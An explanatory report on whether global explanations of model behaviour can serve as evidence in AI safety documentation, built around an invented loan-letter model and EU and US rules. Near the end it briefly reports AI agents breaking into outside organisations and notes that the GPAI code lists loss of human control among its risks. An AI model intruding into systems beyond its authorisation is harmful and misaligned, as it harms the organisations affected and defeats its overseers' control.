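# Global explanation methods as evidence in safety documentation for large language models

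## What global explanations are and when they count as evidence

A global explanation summarises how a machine-learning model behaves over a whole population of inputs. It can be a small decision tree that imitates the model, a curve that traces the effect of one input, or a ranking of inputs by importance. Researchers devised such summaries because many accurate models, including neural networks, are too complex for a person to read. The summaries are now also used in safety documentation. An organisation that supplies an AI system for lending, hiring or medicine often has to document how the system works and why others may rely on it, and a compact account of the model's behaviour is an obvious thing to include. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), for instance, sets out a scheme for making explanations part of the safety case (the structured argument that a system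 is acceptably safe) for clinical AI in Britain's National Health Service. It is harder to say whether the idea carries over to a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in reply, because researchers designed these summaries for quite different models.

### The loan-letter model

Suppose a software company sells a bank a language model that reads loan application letters. Applicants write in their own words about their income, their debts, the purpose of the loan and anything else they think will help. For each letter, the model recommends "approve" or "refer to a human". The company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The example is invented but plausible. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares language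 models with LightGBM, a conventional prediction program, on financial data, although its inputs are structured records rather than letters.

The provider's documentation contains three items. Each refers to input features, which are named, measurable properties of an input, such as the stated income or the presence of a word.

- A small decision tree shows a short series of yes-or-no questions about a letter (is the stated income above £30,000? does the applicant mention a missed payment?) whose answers reproduce most of the model's recommendations.
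- A partial dependence curve for stated income shows what share of the letters the model would approve if every letter stated the same income and stayed otherwise as it was.
- A ranked list of important features shows how much the model's recommendations depend on each feature, with stated income at the top and postcode some way below it.

All three items describe how the model treats many letters. An applicant who wants to know why the model referred her own letter needs a local explanation, which explains one particular output. Two common tools for this are LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for slightly altered copies of one input, and SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for one output among the features. *XAI-Arena* (2026) lists both, along with partial dependence and feature importance, among widely used explanation methods.

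Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a simple model that imitates a complex one everywhere may average out distinct regimes in its behaviour, while one that imitates it locally is accurate only near the input in question. The loan model might, for example, give income great weight for employees and almost none for self-employed applicants. A single curve for all letters would then show a moderate effect of income, which is wrong for both groups. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), likewise warns in *Annexe 3* that a partial dependence curve may average out such differences.

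*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes self-interpretable models, which a person can read directly, from post-hoc explanations, which other software often generates to describe a model that nobody can read. If the bank decided loans with a ten-question decision tree, the tree would itself be the model. The tree in the provider's file is a second model that the provider trained to imitate the original, so the two can disagree.

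The bank could use a readable model instead, but researchers disagree about whether this would sacrifice accuracy. Phillips and colleagues report that some researchers think readable models are less accurate, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases they are not. Rudin's argument is strong where the bank already holds its applicants' details in a table, but it is harder to act on when the details arrive as prose, because someone must first convert the prose into input for a small tree.

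### Three methods made for tables

The tree is the oldest of the three methods. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from a trained neural network. It generates many inputs, has the network classify them, and uses the classifications to choose each question in the tree. It draws each feature's value at random, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four data sets with between 13 and 64 features, including heart-disease records and votes in the US Congress. Trees limited to 15 questions agreed with their networks on 86 to 96 per cent of the test cases. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of no more than 40 units.

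Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence as an aid to reading models that consist of many small trees, and noted that it would serve for any "black box" prediction method. Take a model F and a table of N rows, and write rᵢ for everything in row i except the feature of interest. The partial dependence at a value v is then

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ F(v, rᵢ)

One overwrites a single column of the table with a value v, runs the model on every row, averages the outputs, and repeats this for the next value. Friedman wrote that a collection of such plots "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction" of a model, though it can often give helpful clues.

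In the same year, Breiman's *Random Forests* described the method now called permutation importance. It shuffles a single column, so that each row receives another row's value, and measures how much the model's error rises. Breiman used the votes of 435 members of Congress on 16 issues to predict each member's party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error, and a model that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16. Breiman, too, was cautious and called the approach "only a beginning".

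All three procedures need each input to be a row in a fixed table, because TREPAN fills in every column, partial dependence overwrites one column, and permutation importance shuffles one column. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), in a survey passage, still presents global methods of this kind as tools for tabular data.

### What changes with a language model

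A letter has no income column. One applicant writes "£2,400 a month after tax", another mentions a teacher's salary, and a third doesn't mention income. To set the stated income to £200,000 in every letter, someone has to rewrite sentences, and some of the results will be absurd, such as a hospital porter who earns £200,000 and worries about the rent. A milder form of the problem remains when the original data are a table and each row is converted to text for the model. *TabSHAP* (2026) points out that a single entry such as "Age: 50" spans several tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, so these units don't match the features a person would name.

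A language model may also give different answers to the same letter, since these models commonly choose each token partly by chance. The provider must then summarise the probability of "approve" for each letter, which takes repeated runs to estimate. With 1,000 letters, 20 income values and 10 runs of each version, one partial dependence curve requires 200,000 calls to the model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, observe that safety assurance in traditional engineering depended on the same inputs producing the same outputs. They add that many AI applications run on a model that a third party maintains and may update without notice. A curve computed in March may therefore not describe the model the bank is using in June.

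Language models perform well on a great variety of tasks (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*), and the model behind the loan system might also summarise contracts or write code. For a model that accepts any text, "the whole population of inputs" has no definite meaning. Someone has to specify the population, in this case letters to this bank, along with the instructions that accompany each letter and the version of the model. The explanation is global only relative to that specification. If the bank rewords the instructions, the old curve may no longer hold.

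### Claim, data and reason

Whether any of the three items is evidence depends on what the provider wants to prove with it. Evidence consists of a claim, the data offered for it, and the reason the data support it. This scheme follows a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958 and that safety engineers later adapted. In the ICO's *Annexe 5*, which the regulator is reviewing after a change in the law, an assurance case comprises claims about a system, documented evidence, and arguments that supply the "warrants" connecting the two. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object, and an argument as the rule that connects what we know to the claim. Both works use the word "evidence" for the data alone. That usage is harmless if the claim and the argument are also stated, but it makes it easy to file a chart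 without saying what it is supposed to establish.

Suppose the provider of the loan-letter model claims that income matters more than postcode on average, and that the model never refers an applicant because of a pregnancy. The provider offers the same importance chart as evidence for both claims. To make the chart, the provider took 10,000 letters, shuffled one feature at a time, and counted how many recommendations changed. Shuffling stated income changed 2,100 recommendations, and shuffling postcode changed 300. Forty of the letters mention a pregnancy, and the bar for that feature is too short to see.

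The chart is good evidence for the claim about income, because the claim is about an average over letters and that is what each bar shows. An auditor would still want to know whether the 10,000 letters resemble the bank's real mail, and whether "matters" means the same thing in the claim as in the score. Both are ordinary questions about data that the provider can answer.

The claim about pregnancy is much less well supported. Shuffling can remove the mention of a pregnancy from at most 40 letters and add it to at most 40 others, so it can change at most 80 of the 10,000 recommendations. A model that referred every applicant who mentioned a pregnancy, for that reason alone, would therefore score no more than 0.8 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for postcode. A model that ignored pregnancy would score zero. The two models would look almost the same on a chart whose longest bar stands for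 21 per cent. Chance variation in the answers could also hide the effect of the discrimination entirely. If one recommendation in a hundred changes when the provider runs the same letters again, about 100 recommendations change without any shuffling.

No number of average scores, even if all were exactly zero, could establish the claim. The chart covers only the features that somebody thought to name, and an applicant who writes "we are expecting in June" may not count as mentioning a pregnancy. The word "never" also covers letters that nobody has written yet, whereas the scores are averages over existing letters. A single pair of letters that differ only in the pregnancy and reliably receive different recommendations would be enough to refute the claim.

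The provider could recompute the score on the 40 relevant letters alone. This would be an improvement, because the effect would no longer be diluted by thousands of letters to which it does not apply. But the provider would then be comparing versions of the same letter with and without the pregnancy, which tests the claim directly rather than summarising the model's general behaviour.

### Four conditions

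An explanation has to meet four conditions before an auditor can treat it as evidence.

- **Relevance:** the explanation bears on the claim that the documentation has to support.
- **Fidelity:** the explanation matches what the model does, on inputs that the provider states.
- **Stability:** the explanation stays the same when someone recomputes it, or when the inputs change in ways that should not matter.
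- **Checkability:** someone other than the provider can recompute the explanation or refute it.

The importance chart is not relevant to the pregnancy claim, so it would fail as evidence even if it were technically flawless. Relevance is easy to overlook because it depends on both the explanation and the claim, while research on explanation methods has concentrated on properties of the explanation alone. For example, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates methods on complexity and on faithfulness and robustness, which correspond to fidelity and stability. It then matches the ratings to duties under the European Union's AI Act.

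Fidelity is also easy to confuse with the quality of the model's decisions, which Phillips and colleagues treat separately. The loan model might correctly predict which applicants will repay even if the tree in the file is wrong about how it does so, and a perfectly faithful tree might describe a bad model. A surrogate that matches a model's predictions may also differ from it in which parts of the input mattered, according to *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open language models as stand-ins for closed ones.

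Whether an auditor can check a global explanation depends largely on what the provider hands over. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability, a system's capacity to be independently assessed, from explainability. If a provider filed a clear tree but withheld the letters, instructions and model version behind it, an auditor could read the tree but not test it.

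An outsider can learn a lot about a model from its outputs alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model audited 32 clinical prediction models only by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The formulas it wrote to imitate them reached a mean R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for a human analyst's version. But the typical formula had 128 terms, too many to take in at a glance. The auditor also had clinical variables to work with, whereas an auditor of the loan-letter model would first have to decide which properties of a letter to vary.

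## What the rules for high-stakes uses ask documentation to show

The provider of the loan-letter model cannot freely choose which claims its documentation supports, because legislation and supervisory guidance determine many of them for systems that help decide who gets credit. If the bank lends in both the European Union and the United States, the main rules are the EU's AI Act and the guidance that American bank supervisors issue on models. Both call for information that a global explanation might supply. The AI Act does not require any particular explanation method, and it does not mention surrogate trees, partial dependence or feature importance. The American guidance refers once to "interpretability measures" without specifying any.

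### The technical file under the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems. These systems include those that assess a person's creditworthiness, such as the loan-letter model. The Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the Union market, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

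Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates the system's compliance with the Act's requirements and lets the authorities assess it. Those requirements cover risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency to the deployer, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An account of how the model behaves therefore matters only to the extent that it helps show compliance with one of them.

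The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. The table applies the most relevant items to the loan-letter model.

| Item in Annex IV | What the provider has to establish | What a global explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| General logic of the system and its algorithms | How a letter leads to a recommendation | A readable account of which letters the model tends to approve |
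| Key design choices and their rationale | Why the provider built the system this way, and for which applicants | Nothing, because the reasons lie in the provider's decisions |
| Relevance of the different parameters | How much each "parameter" matters | A ranking, if "parameters" means input features |
| Validation and testing, with signed and dated reports | That the system meets its targets for accuracy and robustness | Ideas about what to test |
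| Accuracy for specific groups | How often the model errs for each group | Nothing, because it describes recommendations without checking whether they were right |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination | That the provider has looked for harmful patterns | A warning, such as an unexpected dependence on postcode |
| Measures that help deployers interpret outputs | That bank staff can read a recommendation correctly | Background on what usually drives the model |

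Annex IV also requires the provider to identify the system's version and describe relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. A curve with no date or version number would be a poor fit for this documentation, even if it were technically sound.

The provider of a credit system will normally assess its own compliance. Of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit and hiring, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The first sceptical reader of the file may therefore be an official who requests it after a complaint. Smaller companies can present the Annex IV information in a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.

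### "General logic" and "parameters"

The phrase "general logic" comes closest to a request for a global explanation. Its meaning is clear for a traditional credit scorecard, which adds up points for factors such as income and debts. The scorecard is the design, and anyone who reads it also knows how the bank treats applicants.

When a system uses a language model, a description of its design does not show how it treats applicants. The provider can truthfully write that the system combines each letter with a set of instructions, passes both to the model, and converts the model's answer into "approve" or "refer to a human". An auditor can verify all of this and still not know which letters the model approves. Nobody wrote the rule that connects letters with recommendations, so the provider cannot copy it into the file. A surrogate tree can substitute for that rule, but the provider discovers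 the tree's questions by studying the finished model.

Annex IV lists "general logic" under "design specifications", next to the design choices and their rationale. That placement favours the account of how the provider built the system, but it does not exclude the tree. An official could reasonably object that a file that doesn't describe the model's behaviour leaves the lending logic unclear. It makes sense to include both and label the tree as an approximation.

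"The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to interpret. If the parameters are input features, a feature-importance ranking meets this requirement almost exactly. But in machine learning, "parameters" usually means the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. The Act uses the word in this sense elsewhere, in its definition of training data, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* reproduces alongside the annex and which refers to fitting a system's "learnable parameters". A statement of the relevance of each of several billion numbers would be useless to a regulator. The word could also cover settings the provider chooses, such as the probability above which the system recommends approval.

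The first and third readings are workable, and a cautious provider could address both. But the claim that the law requires a ranking depends on one noun whose meaning is open to dispute.

The items on discrimination leave less room for interpretation. The provider has to report the metrics it used to assess potentially discriminatory impacts, and a ranking of features by importance is a weak substitute for them. For example, the model might ignore any statement of nationality but refer letters with grammatical mistakes typical of second-language writers. Nationality would then score zero on the importance chart, even if the model approved 70 per cent of letters from native speakers and only 50 per cent of those from equally creditworthy non-native speakers. Comparing approval rates would reveal this gap. The ranking could reveal its cause only if grammar was among the features.

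### What the bank's staff must be able to do

Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who work with the system. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its capabilities and limits. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualification seems to allow for systems without that ability.

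Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, and override it. The article mentions the "interpretation tools and methods available" only as an example of what to take into account when interpreting output. This is the closest the Act comes to mentioning explanation methods. A provider that has a useful tool clearly should take it into account, but the article does not require anyone to create one.

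Both articles depend on what bank employees can do, so the natural evidence is a trial with them. The provider could give reviewers a set of letters, some with recommendations it knows are wrong, and count how many errors they catch with and without the tree. A tree that matches the model on 95 per cent of letters might still fail such a trial, because reviewers who have learned the tree may trust the model most on the letters where the two disagree.

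A global explanation has one use in oversight. If the bank acts on every "approve" automatically, its staff read only the letters that the model refers to them, so they never see a pattern of bad approvals form. A summary of all the letters could alert them to one, for instance by showing that the model has begun to approve almost anyone who mentions a government job. They would then have to read some of those letters to find out whether anything was wrong.

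### What the applicant can demand

Article 86 gives people the right to ask the deployer for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system in an Annex III use seriously affects them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank, as the deployer, must provide it, but may depend on the provider for the information.

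A general description can cover the system's role, for example that the model reads every letter first and a member of staff reads those it refers. It cannot establish the main elements of one decision. The provider's tree might show that the model usually refers applicants with an income below £30,000. An applicant who earns £28,000 would naturally assume that her income was the reason, even if the model referred her letter because she mentioned a pregnancy in it.

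Article 86 applies only where other Union law does not already provide such a right, and data protection law often does. The leading case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she sought an explanation from the company that ran the check. The Court held that such a customer is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the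 competing interests.

Two parts of this ruling are relevant to global explanations. The first is the word "actually", because a surrogate tree that disagrees with the model about an applicant's letter sets out principles that the model did not apply to her. The second is the suggestion about different data. A partial dependence curve varies the stated income, but it shows the average effect over everyone's letters, so the bank would do better to change the income in her own letter and run the model again.

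The ruling concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, and the bank could argue that a person decides every referred application. That argument may fail, because in 2023 the same court held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21) that a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

### Later dates and late standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed Articles 11, 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for credit systems was 2 August 2026. Accounts of the postponement give different adoption dates because the procedure had several stages. According to the regulation's text, the European Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation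 on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication.

Whether Article 86 already applies is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter and has the general starting date of 2 August 2026, so on its wording the right already exists. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply.

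Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. If the provider sells the loan-letter model before December 2027, it may not need an Annex IV file until it makes such a change. Replacing the underlying language model would almost certainly count as significant. Whether rewording the instructions would count is less clear, even though it might change just as many recommendations.

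The legislators gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. In July 2026 the European Union still described the availability of standards as "delayed" and told the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. A standard could recommend an explanation method or set a minimum fidelity without any change to the Act. Where a provider has applied no harmonised standard, Annex IV requires it to describe its own solutions in detail, and it also has to justify its choice of explanation method.

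### What American bank examiners look for

American supervisors assess the same bank for "model risk", the danger of losses from decisions based on faulty or misused models. From 2011 their main guidance was a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

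The guidance divides validation, the process of checking whether a model works as expected, into three parts: conceptual soundness, which concerns the model's design, assumptions and data; a comparison of the model's outputs with what later happened; and continued monitoring. Interpretability appears under conceptual soundness, where the agencies suggest that for some models it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" than to evaluate the theory behind the design.

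A global explanation suits this purpose well because the claim being checked is about the model's general tendencies, which a global explanation describes. No theory predicts how a model with thousands of branching rules should treat income, but a validator can plot the curve and see whether approvals rise with income, as a credit officer would expect. If approvals fall between £40,000 and £50,000, the validator has something to investigate. The AI Act does not give global explanations such a clear role.

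A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies to kinds of model and makes no exception for modest uses, which weakens the argument that a language model restricted to two answers is a classifier. The guidance is also not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for disregarding it, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its short passage on documentation contains nothing like the checklist in Annex IV. The OCC (2026) presented the revision as part of an effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

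The exclusion left a gap at a time when banks might need guidance. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), an OCC report published in spring 2026 anticipated that banks might extend generative AI to "material financial decisions" and listed "lack of explainability" and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties. The agencies also announced plans to ask for public comment on model risk management for AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* observed that bankers meanwhile had to work out many of the problems themselves.

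On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title reflects a recent executive order and uses "super intelligence" for what officials previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC lists credit decisions among the relevant uses and describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to others, so the loan-letter model falls within its scope. The framework creates no new duties, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

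This framework uses explainability in an unusual way, to help decide how much other evidence a bank should gather. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists explainability as one of several factors that may determine how risky a use is, along with the consequences of a decision, how easily it can be reversed and the sensitivity of the data. A model that nobody can explain might therefore land in a higher risk class, where the framework contemplates closer human oversight and more independent validation.

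That other evidence belongs to a part of the framework called "Assurance", which concerns proof that controls continue to work. Assurance comprises testing, documentation and auditability, oversight of vendors, and internal audit. Morrison Foerster report that a bank may need to adapt its model risk checks to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor continuously updates, and that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An importance chart can help with monitoring average performance but, as with the 40 letters that mention a pregnancy, hardly helps with monitoring rare events.

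### Do the rules invite global explanations?

The rules can be read as calling for global explanations. Annex IV calls for the general logic and the relevance of parameters, Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, and SR 26-2 mentions interpretability measures. A provider that wants to satisfy all three will look for a compact account of the model's behaviour, which the familiar global explanation methods produce.

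Sovrano and colleagues selected ten explanation methods that appeared in at least 10 of 30 recent surveys and rated each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. A legal expert among them decided which properties each provision of the AI Act requires. On their analysis, Annex IV requires a global explanation that can be produced before any particular decision, which excludes methods that explain only single decisions, such as LIME. It also requires three properties under faithfulness, two under robustness and one, level of detail, under complexity.

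The calculation for Annex IV is simple, since all six properties count as mandatory. One divides each rating by five, averages the ratings within each of the three groups, and then averages the three results. A surrogate decision tree has ratings of 2, 3 and 3 for faithfulness, 1 and 2 for robustness, and 5 for detail:

score = (0.53 + 0.30 + 1.00) / 3 = 0.61

SHAP, whose explanations of single outputs can be combined into a global summary, scores highest at 0.76. RuleSHAP, which uses SHAP to select a set of if-then rules, follows with 0.73, and partial dependence scores 0.70. The tree scores lowest of the six remaining methods. Sovrano and colleagues recommend SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence, but still suggest compressing the results into trees or rules for the Annex IV file.

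The decimal scores are less precise than they look, because the ratings behind them come from the researchers' judgement of published work. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then changed every one. They state that the results do not prove compliance and that the ratings have meaning only in comparison with one another. The rankings held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the ratings, which involve most of the judgement. For faithfulness and robustness under Annex IV, the test could not have changed anything, because all the weights are equal and a uniform shift cancels out.

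Weighting the three groups equally also has a large effect on the scores. The tree's single top mark for detail counts as much as its three faithfulness marks combined, and leaving detail out lowers its score to 0.42. Each method receives one set of ratings for all purposes, so partial dependence scores the same for a model that processes tables as for one that processes letters.

Sovrano and colleagues assume that Annex IV imposes requirements on explanations, and then ask which method best meets them. Their ranking therefore cannot show that the law requires an explanation, though it can guide a provider that has already decided to include one.

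On the other reading, the rules ask for tests and design records, and explanations are supplementary. The wording of Annex IV gives this reading considerable support. For tests, the provider must describe the data and metrics and include logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. The provider has no comparable duties for explanations, and does not even have to state how closely an explanation matches the model. If legislators had meant officials to rely on explanations as proof, they would presumably have required at least that statement.

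Google's *Applying Existing AI/ML Model Risk Management Guidance* takes a similar view of the American rules. It argues that outcome-focused testing should come first, and that explainability helps with specific outputs but may not be enough to show that a whole model is sound. Google sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in a standard that opaque models can meet. The paper also addressed the 2011 guidance, which no longer applies. Its point about soundness holds regardless of Google's interest, though, because a faithful explanation can describe a bad model.

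Outcome tests in lending are incomplete because the bank learns whether approved applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. Tests also cover only the problems that somebody thought to look for. A curve or ranking that shows a strange dependence can prompt a test missing from the plan, which is a good reason to compute curves and rankings even if no rule requires them.

The second reading fits the texts better. It leaves only two places where a global explanation could matter. In the European file, it may be the most informative thing a provider can offer to describe the "general logic". In American guidance, it would count as evidence of conceptual soundness in its own right if the model were not generative. The provider of the loan-letter model will need other evidence for claims about accuracy, discrimination or an individual applicant.

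## What the rules for general-purpose models ask documentation to show

The company that sells the loan-letter system probably pays for access to a language model from another company, such as OpenAI or Mistral. The AI Act calls both companies providers, but for clarity this section calls the one that supplies the model the developer. The developer has its own duties under the Act, which concern the model itself and begin when it goes on the market, before anyone has chosen a use for it. The model's documentation therefore cannot describe how it treats applicants for credit.

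### What every developer has to document

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the developer of any general-purpose model four duties. The developer must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and supply it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its parameters public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

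Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the energy used in training. The developer must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable", which repeats a phrase that caused trouble in the rules for high-risk systems. The quotation is from *Annex XI*, an online copy maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk.

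For the loan-letter system, "parameters" could plausibly mean input features. That reading is much less plausible for a general-purpose model, which has no fixed input features to rank. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the standard form for this information, also counts against that reading. It puts the phrase in a field on the training process, recommends 400 words for the whole field and supplies a sample answer. The sample describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. It contains no ranking and mentions no input features, so a developer who follows it will not produce a global explanation.

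The form also specifies who receives each entry. The account of training is for the authorities only. The loan-letter provider would receive other entries, such as the intended uses, the maximum length of an input and a general description of how the developer cleaned the training data. It can ask for more if it needs more to meet its own duties. A developer who has signed the EU's code of practice for these models should normally answer within 14 days, according to the *Transparency Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of part of the code. The provider might reasonably ask whether the developer has tested the model on second-language writers. It could not expect a ranking of the features that matter in loan letters, because the developer has never seen the letters.

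### Models with systemic risk

Further duties apply to the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said on a Future of Life Institute page that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind.

*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires these developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluations, including their results, criteria and metrics. Neither text requires developers to explain how the model gets from an input to an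 output.

Article 55 is short, and the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory reports its findings to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain:

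- a description of the model, its versions, its expected uses and the way the developer intends it to behave, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request);
- a detailed justification for regarding the risks as acceptable, with safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail;
- the results of the risk analysis, including a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
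- all relevant evaluation results, an account of how the developer ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each;
- every safeguard, how it meets the Code's requirements, and its limitations;
- available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no outsider evaluated the model;
- any development that changes the wider risks, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

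The required random samples let an official read some of what the model did and compare it with the developer's summary. The AI Office can ask for many more samples.

The Code's examples of suitable evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, practical tasks, simulations and red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing). It also lists human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Evaluators can use a substitute task where the real one would involve classified material.

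The Safety and Security chapter does not use the word "interpretability", but it lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. It suggests "transparency-increasing techniques" as one way to show that an evaluation is sound, and gives the example of a readable reasoning trace, which is the working some models write out before they answer. Evaluators should also have access, where appropriate, to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. None of these provisions requires a tree, curve or ranking that relates inputs to outputs.

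A developer could still submit a global explanation, since the list of methods is open-ended. But under the Code, evaluation results should be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. A feature ranking offered as an evaluation would have to meet these standards, which overlap with fidelity and checkability.

### What the Code is worth in law

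Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, consider the Code an adequate way to show compliance. The page lists 21 companies that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

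Signing the Code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, and the Code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A future standard could add an explanation method, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

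The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Outside evaluators could therefore check much more than the developer documented.

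According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents in which the two companies' AI agents broke into outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, but the topics Virkkunen named suggest that the regulator wants to see evidence about tests and controls.

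### California and New York

Two American states have laws on the same class of models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version taking effect, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law.

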